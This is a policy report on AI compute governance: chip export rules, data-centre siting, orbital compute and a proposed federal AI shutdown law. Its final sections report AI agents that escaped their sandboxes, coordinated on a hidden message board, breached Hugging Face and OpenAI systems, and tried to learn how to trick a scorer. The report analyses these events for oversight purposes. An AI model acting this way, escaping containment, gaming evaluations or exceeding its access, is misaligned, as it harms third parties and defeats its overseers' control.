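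Small orders had a separate allowance of 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build in many countries, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq. They could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group.

Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the arrangement to Allied rationing in the First World War. India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle group, and companies there would have had to race for their country's quota unless they qualified for special status. Industry and allied governments were protesting against the rule when the Trump administration abandoned it.

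Under the Diffusion Rule, the national quota might have been exhausted when a data centre in Poland wanted to import chips, even if all its customers were Polish. The data centre can now import any number of chips without a licence if it keeps covered companies below the threshold. A Malaysian-owned data centre is worse off in one respect, because it needs a licence even for a modest order that the old small-order allowance would have covered.

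News reports in March 2026 described a BIS draft with a wider licensing requirement than the one it issued in November. Policy on direct sales to China had meanwhile loosened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, and in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales, as Pillsbury explain. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. A Chinese company may therefore apply to buy H200s for use in China, while a data centre in Japan needs permission to rent that company 758 of them.

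### Authority, allies and shell companies

The most basic objection is that BIS may lack the power to regulate remote access. BIS advised in 2009 that the export rules did not cover rented computing capacity, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud services. WilmerHale points out that the bill has not become law, and that BIS's support for it suggests officials thought they needed the legislation.

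BIS answers that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves. That answer is stronger when a supplier ships a chip abroad, which is plainly an export, than when a foreign data centre switches a chip it already owns to a new customer. BIS has to describe that switch as a transfer, which a court might not accept.

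BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company with headquarters or a parent in a covered country. BIS now says this rule always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's compute, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The rule's text never expressly covered such cases, and Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. Nvidia seems to have been preparing for a similar test. Earlier in November it told data centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

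A second complaint is that the rule burdens friendly countries. In Johor, an American cloud company can receive chips as long as its supplier files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. The rule also tightens controls on factories that make advanced chips for outside designers, to stop Chinese firms from having their own designs manufactured abroad. Holland & Knight expect this to disrupt chip designers in Israel immediately, because those designers cannot obtain one of the two kinds of approval that the factories now look for. Katten replies that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips freely if they avoid covered customers. The rule is a lighter burden than the Diffusion Rule's caps for most countries, but a heavy one for the five that BIS singled out.

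Chinese companies may try to evade the rule through shell companies. A firm could set up a company in Singapore with local directors, have a friendly lawyer hold the shares, and rent 1,000 H100s through it. The ownership checks are meant to expose this and will probably catch careless attempts. But the supplier relies on the data centre's checks, and the data centre relies largely on documents from the customer. If the documents are forged well enough, only the customer has knowledge of the violation. BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which gives Malaysia and Singapore a reason to investigate shell companies themselves.

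BIS may also lack the capacity to enforce the rule. Officials must judge every licence application separately, read monthly reports from suppliers to five countries, and watch for evasion in the rest of the world. The presumption of knowledge reduces this work by making suppliers do most of the investigating at their own expense, but it works only if suppliers expect someone to check their work. BIS will therefore have to find and punish some early violations to avoid the poor compliance that banks once showed. The violators it can find most easily may be honest companies that misread the rule.

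### Locating a chip by its reply time

Customer checks do little to stop smuggling, such as when someone orders chips for a data centre in Malaysia and sends them on to China. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's advanced B300 chips had turned up in a data centre used by the state-owned company China Telecom. To check whether a shipment is still at the location listed in its paperwork, an official may have to visit the building. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would instead use the chip itself to provide evidence of its location.

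The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that export-controlled chips be equipped with location verification before export. The department would choose the technique. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. A bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass the measure before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

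The most discussed technique uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server.

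Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so a reply in 5 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. The owner cannot fake a fast reply by tampering with the connection, because tampering can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Servers in several cities can narrow the area further, since each reply time limits how far the chip can be from that server.

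A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres of the server, including both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Regulators would need servers close to where chips are supposed to be, and even that may not be enough near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip was still in Vietnam.

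The method also depends on each chip's key staying secret. If a smuggler extracted the key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could respond in place of a chip that was already in Shenzhen. A chip that does not respond might be in China, but it might also be switched off or in a secure facility that blocks outside connections. BIS would have to decide how long a chip can go without responding before someone investigates. The requirement would apply when a chip is exported or transferred, so it would not cover most chips already installed abroad.

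Location checks would probably add only a modest cost for a large data centre with a permanent internet connection. Some foreign buyers will object to American servers regularly checking their hardware, and could turn to Chinese chips. A location check does not require a remote off switch or access to the customer's data, but buyers would have to trust the manufacturer not to have added either.

Even a perfect location check would not enforce the November rule on rentals, because it would not show who was renting the chips. If a company in Shenzhen rented a thousand H100s in Kuala Lumpur, they would respond to the server in Singapore just as quickly as before. An inspector would need the data centre's customer records to find out who was using the chips, and the kind of access to the machines that some treaty proposals envisage to find out what those customers were running.

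## Where data centres may be built: local votes, right-to-compute laws and orbit

Export rules govern who may buy or rent advanced chips, but mostly let companies choose where to build. In the United States, a company needs land with the right zoning, a connection to the electricity grid, and usually state permits for air pollution and construction run-off. Many of the voters and officials who control these approvals turned against data centres in 2026, mainly over power, water, noise and farmland, though they have no mandate to decide what the AI inside may do.

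### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio. Other counts are higher, partly because they cover different periods. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a tally of at least 50 for the whole year. Some towns also held several votes at once. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, voted down four separate rezonings, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

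The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six outright bans, despite its headline. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard each passed one with about three-quarters of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Most of the other measures were narrower, so Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) overstates the results when it describes nearly all of them as bans or as halts to every planned project. Some towns paused approvals for a period such as 180 days, and others now require a public vote before a large project can go ahead. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory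 public hearings for large industrial projects.

The most common limit, especially in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review say a cap of this size allows what the public thinks of as a normal data centre but blocks giant ones. Critics say the figure has no clear technical basis and relies on outdated data about data centre sizes.

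Nobody chose the 25-megawatt cap with AI training in mind, and it would do little to prevent it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that an H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts, so a 25-megawatt site might run 15,000 of them and have power left for cooling and networking. At their full rated speed of 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would take 77 days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. At realistic speeds it might take half a year. A town could therefore enforce its cap and still host a training run large enough that federal officials once wanted it reported, while rejecting a larger data centre that only stored bank records.

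The votes also have little effect on existing data centres. State law often protects companies that already have their approvals, and National Law Review's lawyers expect owners of existing sites to charge higher rents because they will face less new competition. But local officials now have a strong reason to refuse new projects. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centres and on the same day removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta, including the mayor.

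### The Texas pause

Texas restricted new data centres through grid connections rather than zoning. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main grid, to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every project in the queue. Large users had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026).

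Developers had to disclose their financing, tax breaks, expected power and water use, plans for limiting noise and traffic, and who owned or controlled the project. Abbott's list did not cover the models that a data centre would train or run. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that the pause applied equally to AI, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud storage. The pause probably did not apply in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power.

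The audit showed how a regulator can get information from this industry. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the utility regulator had earlier surveyed 377 data centre firms about water and power, and only 28 replied. Once a grid connection depended on the answers, 95 per cent of projects responded to a survey of more than 250 questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). A regulator that wanted to know who was training large models could presumably add that question and get a similar response, though it would still need a way to check the answers. Developers remain reluctant to share this information with the public. By 3 December, only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they would let ERCOT publish their individual answers.

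In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, state regulators resumed issuing them in November and soon granted SpaceX an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it a week later. By then Abbott had lost his seat to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass stricter laws.

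Bills in Congress mostly treat data centres and AI safety as separate subjects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would direct federal energy regulators to protect other customers from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Proposals for a federal AI agency are in different bills.

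### Would fewer data centres slow dangerous AI?

Some people who fear AI itself also want to stop data centres, and might welcome these votes whatever the voters' reasons. The campaign group ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outsmart and outcompete humanity, but it does not want to stop data centres. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, sets out the group's objections to a US ban on new ones.

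Leahy and Alfour argue that AI companies would pursue superintelligence by other routes. The companies already own or rent many data centres, and better algorithms would let them train stronger models on the same chips. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs $73. Companies could also build in the United Arab Emirates or elsewhere, and Chinese developers would carry on regardless. If the United States alone imposed a ban, it would therefore give up economic and military strength without removing the danger. Leahy and Alfour prefer an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

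The GPT-2 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the saving came from newer chips and because it shows only that repeating old work gets cheaper, not that the frontier can advance without new hardware. Researchers also need compute to test ideas for better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent half its 2025 compute on research and training, which suggests how much they need. A shortage of sites should therefore slow progress on algorithms too. Leahy and Alfour themselves accept that a ban would constrain one part of the supply chain. A delay of even a year or two could be worthwhile if governments used it to write safety rules.

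This reply is a much stronger argument for a national ban than for forty local ones. A developer that loses a vote in Piqua can try the next county, or build its own gas plant in Texas and avoid the grid. Scattered limits will probably raise the cost of computing power and change where companies build. They could cause a serious delay if many more places adopt them, but the companies with the most money and existing capacity would be the last affected.

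### A right to compute

While towns were restricting data centres, some state legislators were trying to limit the government's power to restrict computing. Montana passed the first right-to-compute law in 2025. State Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the bill in January, partly to attract investment in AI and data centres, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it in April. Under the Act, any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

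American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, when a government restricts speech because of its content, and the government often loses. Ordinary business regulation needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, which is much easier to show. Montana's law moves the test for rules about computers closer to strict scrutiny.

The Act still allows restrictions, and it lists some interests that count as compelling. The state may require a risk-management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. It may act against fraud and against people who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes. It may also prevent or stop a common-law nuisance from a data centre, meaning an unreasonable interference with neighbours' use of their land, such as constant loud noise. Laws against hacking still apply because the Act protects only lawful uses.

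Montana's right-to-compute law would make a 25-megawatt cap harder to defend there than in Ohio. If the city of Billings adopted a cap to protect the grid, a developer could argue that the city should instead have made large users pay for their own power lines. The city might answer that zoning restricts the use of land and leaves everyone free to compute elsewhere. A court would have to decide. The law's test would apply more directly to a state licence for large training runs, which would restrict computing itself. It would not apply to federal rules, because a state cannot limit Congress or BIS.

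Supporters of right-to-compute laws regard computing as an extension of thought. The campaign Right to Compute compares it to the printing press and notes that the Soviet Union controlled copying machines to suppress dissent. It argues that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would invite abuse, because ordinary people could not compete with those organisations or defend themselves against them. It also objects that officials in the United States and the EU could change FLOP thresholds without a legislative vote. A proposed amendment to New Hampshire's constitution would go further than Montana's statute, because a later legislature could not repeal it by an ordinary vote.

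The comparison with printing is persuasive for a person with a laptop and the open-weight models they might run, but much less so for a company with 100,000 chips, whose building can raise a town's electricity bills and whose models can affect people who never agreed to use them. The Act protects both the person and the company. Its test also suits familiar harms better than new ones. A government that wants to prevent a kind of accident that has not yet happened will struggle to show that a restriction is "demonstrably necessary", and people may be harmed before it has the evidence. A legislature could reduce this problem by protecting individuals and small users while leaving the largest data centres under the ordinary test.

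### Data centres in orbit

A company could avoid town votes and the Texas grid by putting its chips in space. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio in the United States, for permission to operate up to one million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes satellites that would fly 500 to 2,000 kilometres up, pass data to one another by laser, and reach the ground through SpaceX's Starlink network. SpaceX also asked the agency to waive its usual deployment deadlines and the bond that goes with them. Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin has a similar request pending, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

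New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts. That would power at most about 200 H100s, so four satellites could exceed the limit in the November export rule. A million satellites would generate up to 250 gigawatts, about 25 times what all the world's AI hardware needed in January 2026. In KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Becker calls the plan "a fantasy", partly because it is hard to get rid of heat in a vacuum. But even a few thousand satellites would make a large data centre.

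The FCC approved the plan with conditions on 25 November 2026. SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The agency accepted the company's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 kilometres, and SpaceX must file another application before going higher. In the sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), all 998,240 satellites fly above 680 kilometres. Unless SpaceX has changed the layout since March, it cannot yet launch any of them.

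The FCC reviews radio interference, orbital debris and whether a system serves the public interest. Here it mainly licensed the backup radio links, as TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports. It set aside environmental objections as outside its authority. The environmental law group Earthjustice says the agency broke the law by skipping an environmental review, while SpaceX argues that the relevant statute does not apply to operations in space and that other agencies already review its launches. The leaders of the House Science Committee think even rules on collisions exceed the FCC's job of managing radio spectrum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order* (2026). The FCC would have an even weaker legal basis for a rule about AI models.

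Jurisdiction over a satellite is fairly clear. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space, whichever countries it passes over. Article VI makes states responsible for what their private companies do there, and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those companies. The United States could therefore apply its law to a model running on one of SpaceX's satellites. A company that disliked American law could try to license and register its satellites through another country, much as shipowners register ships under foreign flags.

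US export regulations appear to leave a gap for computing in orbit. They do not count launching an item into space as an export, and the November rule on remote access covers chips in foreign countries. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Tokyo could apparently rent the same capacity in orbit from an American operator without one, unless BIS closes the gap.

Inspectors could count the chips in an orbital data centre before launch, and nobody could easily add more afterwards. Satellites are easy to find, and SpaceX says it publishes the positions of its own about once an hour. But an inspector could not visit a satellite to see what it was running, and would have to rely on data the operator sent down. The Outer Space Treaty gives states a right to visit one another's installations only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. A treaty that confined AI chips to monitored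 sites would have to ban orbital data centres or find a way to monitor them remotely.

To shut down a model running in orbit, the US government would order SpaceX to send a command. Revoking the radio licence would not stop the model, because the satellites communicate mainly by laser and could keep computing without the radio frequencies. It might even make a shutdown harder by removing the backup channel for commands. Another country could close the Starlink ground stations on its territory, which would cut off local users but leave the model running.

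A data centre in orbit would be difficult to shut down if its operator lost control of the command system to hackers or to the AI itself. A utility could cut power to a building on the ground, but a satellite has its own solar panels, and shooting it down would scatter debris among thousands of other satellites. A separate receiver that could cut power to the chips would solve part of this problem, but engineers would have to install it before launch.

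## A legal power to shut down AI systems: the AI Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of AI agents running on its research systems. It could have stopped them at any time, but it did not notice what they were doing until 19 July, a week after they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two days after OpenAI made its role public, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order AI companies to slow down their models or shut them off.

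### The July 2026 breach

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws in software. It ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and did not give them internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model it had no plans to release. By 8 July, agents running this model had reached the internet and set up a shared message board, although OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. On 11 and 12 July, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and some private data. They also broke into OpenAI's internal network and by 19 July had full control of a research cluster.

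Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the agents. They connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

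OpenAI then let in two investigators from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned over six days at the company. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to a summary by Greenblatt. He estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

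The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. Many agents had already worked out how to cheat, but their messages show that they were worried the automatic scorer would detect it. Greenblatt reports that, in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, agents most often said they were joining the attack to learn how the scorer operated so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part.

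OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, during training, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had software for monitoring its agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests.

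Much of this account depends on OpenAI's own report. Fortune (2026) notes that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's network. The agreed scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release for two weeks. This kind of training rewards a model's successes at tasks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training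 run on hold while it experimented with smaller ones.

OpenAI put stronger barriers around its sandboxes and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute of the work it covers.

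OpenAI later replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay favoured the system because OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the same incident. An incident on 20 September was a better test. A model in training got past the new network barriers and gained limited access to the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

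Detection had improved, but containment had failed again two months after the first breach. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same report describes the Control Room, a system that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch. By November OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and using its strongest models to look for ways out, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

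OpenAI's announcement in July prompted its rival Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside testing company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar criticises Anthropic for taking about three months to detect the earliest incident, which happened in April. According to the letter, nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have found it.

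Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the computer carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. This rule addresses one of the main causes of the July breach. Anthropic does not expect testing to catch everything, and in a later assessment it acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

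These measures were expensive, and both companies seem to have taken them seriously. But each company decided for itself how long to pause and what counted as a sufficient repair. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has complained that such decisions put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it doesn't know whether other developers apply comparable standards. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

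### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

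In a safety case, developers would have to argue that the model cannot get out of its sandbox, cite testers' attempts to break the sandbox, and explain what would happen if the testers had missed a flaw. An ordinary safety checklist might cover just whether the sandbox blocks internet access. OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would use versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could access, and would store records of the agents' activity where nobody can edit them.

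According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The managers in charge of training would be accountable, in their performance reviews, for the safety case and any incidents.

The veto would probably have helped in July if the managers had known about the message board in May. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and the July agents were in a test. A developer could follow the guidelines fully during training and still run a poorly monitored evaluation afterwards. The reviewers also all work for the developer, whereas a nuclear operator usually has to convince an outside regulator whose income does not depend on the plant opening on time. OpenAI calls safety cases a "north star" and doubts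 that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

By early December OpenAI wanted industry-wide standards. InfoCom reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its model crossed each limit. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

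### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill that followed the breach covers enforcement only in an emergency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects government networks and essential services from attack.

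A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.8 × 10^26 operations at full rated speed. This is the same order of magnitude as the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. Unlike a FLOP threshold, a dollar threshold allows more computation as chips become cheaper.

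The bill covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It would also not cover a developer that published its model's weights and ran no paid service of its own.

If officials apply the revenue test to each model separately, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would have no duties for that model until 2028, when the developer might already have replaced it. The sponsors presumably meant to count a company's combined revenue from all its covered systems. Homeland Security could settle this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department could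 also use that power to extend the law to companies that Congress had left out.

### What can trigger an order

The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds. The first is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include a system removing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

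Three of the four require no deaths or damage, so the department could act before a serious accident. But the definition of losing control is very broad. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a program that keeps failing a test, and the agent deletes the test. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Developers often see minor cheating of this kind, and companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days of learning of them. If they reported all such cheating, CISA might have trouble finding the few cases that mattered, so it would need to explain early on what counts.

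### From slower service to a full shutdown

Under the bill, companies would build the controls and carry out the orders, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to their servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to require each covered company to be able to stop a system from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

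It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to how severe and immediate the danger is. A company might disable one ability, such as running code, move customers to an earlier version, or reduce the computing power available to the model. If a company had 20,000 chips running 555 copies of a model, an order to halve the chips would leave it with 277 copies. Halving the chips could slow an attack that relied on many agents, such as the one in July, but it would not make the remaining agents safer.

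An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing it. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied.

CISA would verify this through an audit, the system's operating data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. This is easier than checking a training run, since the company has told officials which system to look at and has had to keep the evidence. Even so, records from one data centre cannot show that no copy is running in another. The bill would also let officials subpoena documents and testimony, a power the outside investigators at OpenAI lacked.

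A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, so a company with a strong case might lose weeks of business.

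Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would be severe for a company just above the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, would lose about 15 per cent of its revenue and might prefer to pay the fine rather than comply. Homeland Security could refer such a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order the company to comply.

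A grace period for technical defects could weaken the basic duty. A company commits no violation if it corrects a defect within 30 days of discovering it, which is reasonable for a late form or a broken reporting page. But if a software fault made a shutdown command fail during an emergency, the company might avoid any penalty by repairing the fault three weeks later. Congress could fix this by excluding the shutdown controls from the grace period.

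The schedule is also odd. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut down a system, but the deadline for making companies able to do so comes 90 days earlier.

### Applying the bill to the July breach

Lieu and Moran presented the bill as a response to the breach, but the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. This may explain why the breach fits the bill poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two mismatches. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the breach began inside a test. The bill also concerns systems offered to others, and the main model was unreleased.

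The testing exemption is the more serious of the two. Homeland Security could argue that the exemption stopped applying when the agents reached Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, as taking place in a controlled environment, and another company's servers are not part of one. OpenAI could answer that everything the agents did was part of a structured test because they were still working on the tasks it had set them. The bill does not define "structured testing" separately, and the department would have to resolve this question before it could issue an order.

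The bill might cover the research model even though it is unreleased. The bill defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing power, while the requirement to offer the system to others is part of the definition of a covered company. OpenAI could qualify through its public products, and officials could then argue that its duties extend to every system it has that cost enough to develop. OpenAI would reply that a company is covered only for the particular system it sells. Nobody has published the cost of the research model, though OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. For the small share of the activity that came from GPT-5.6 Sol itself, only the testing exemption would be in dispute.

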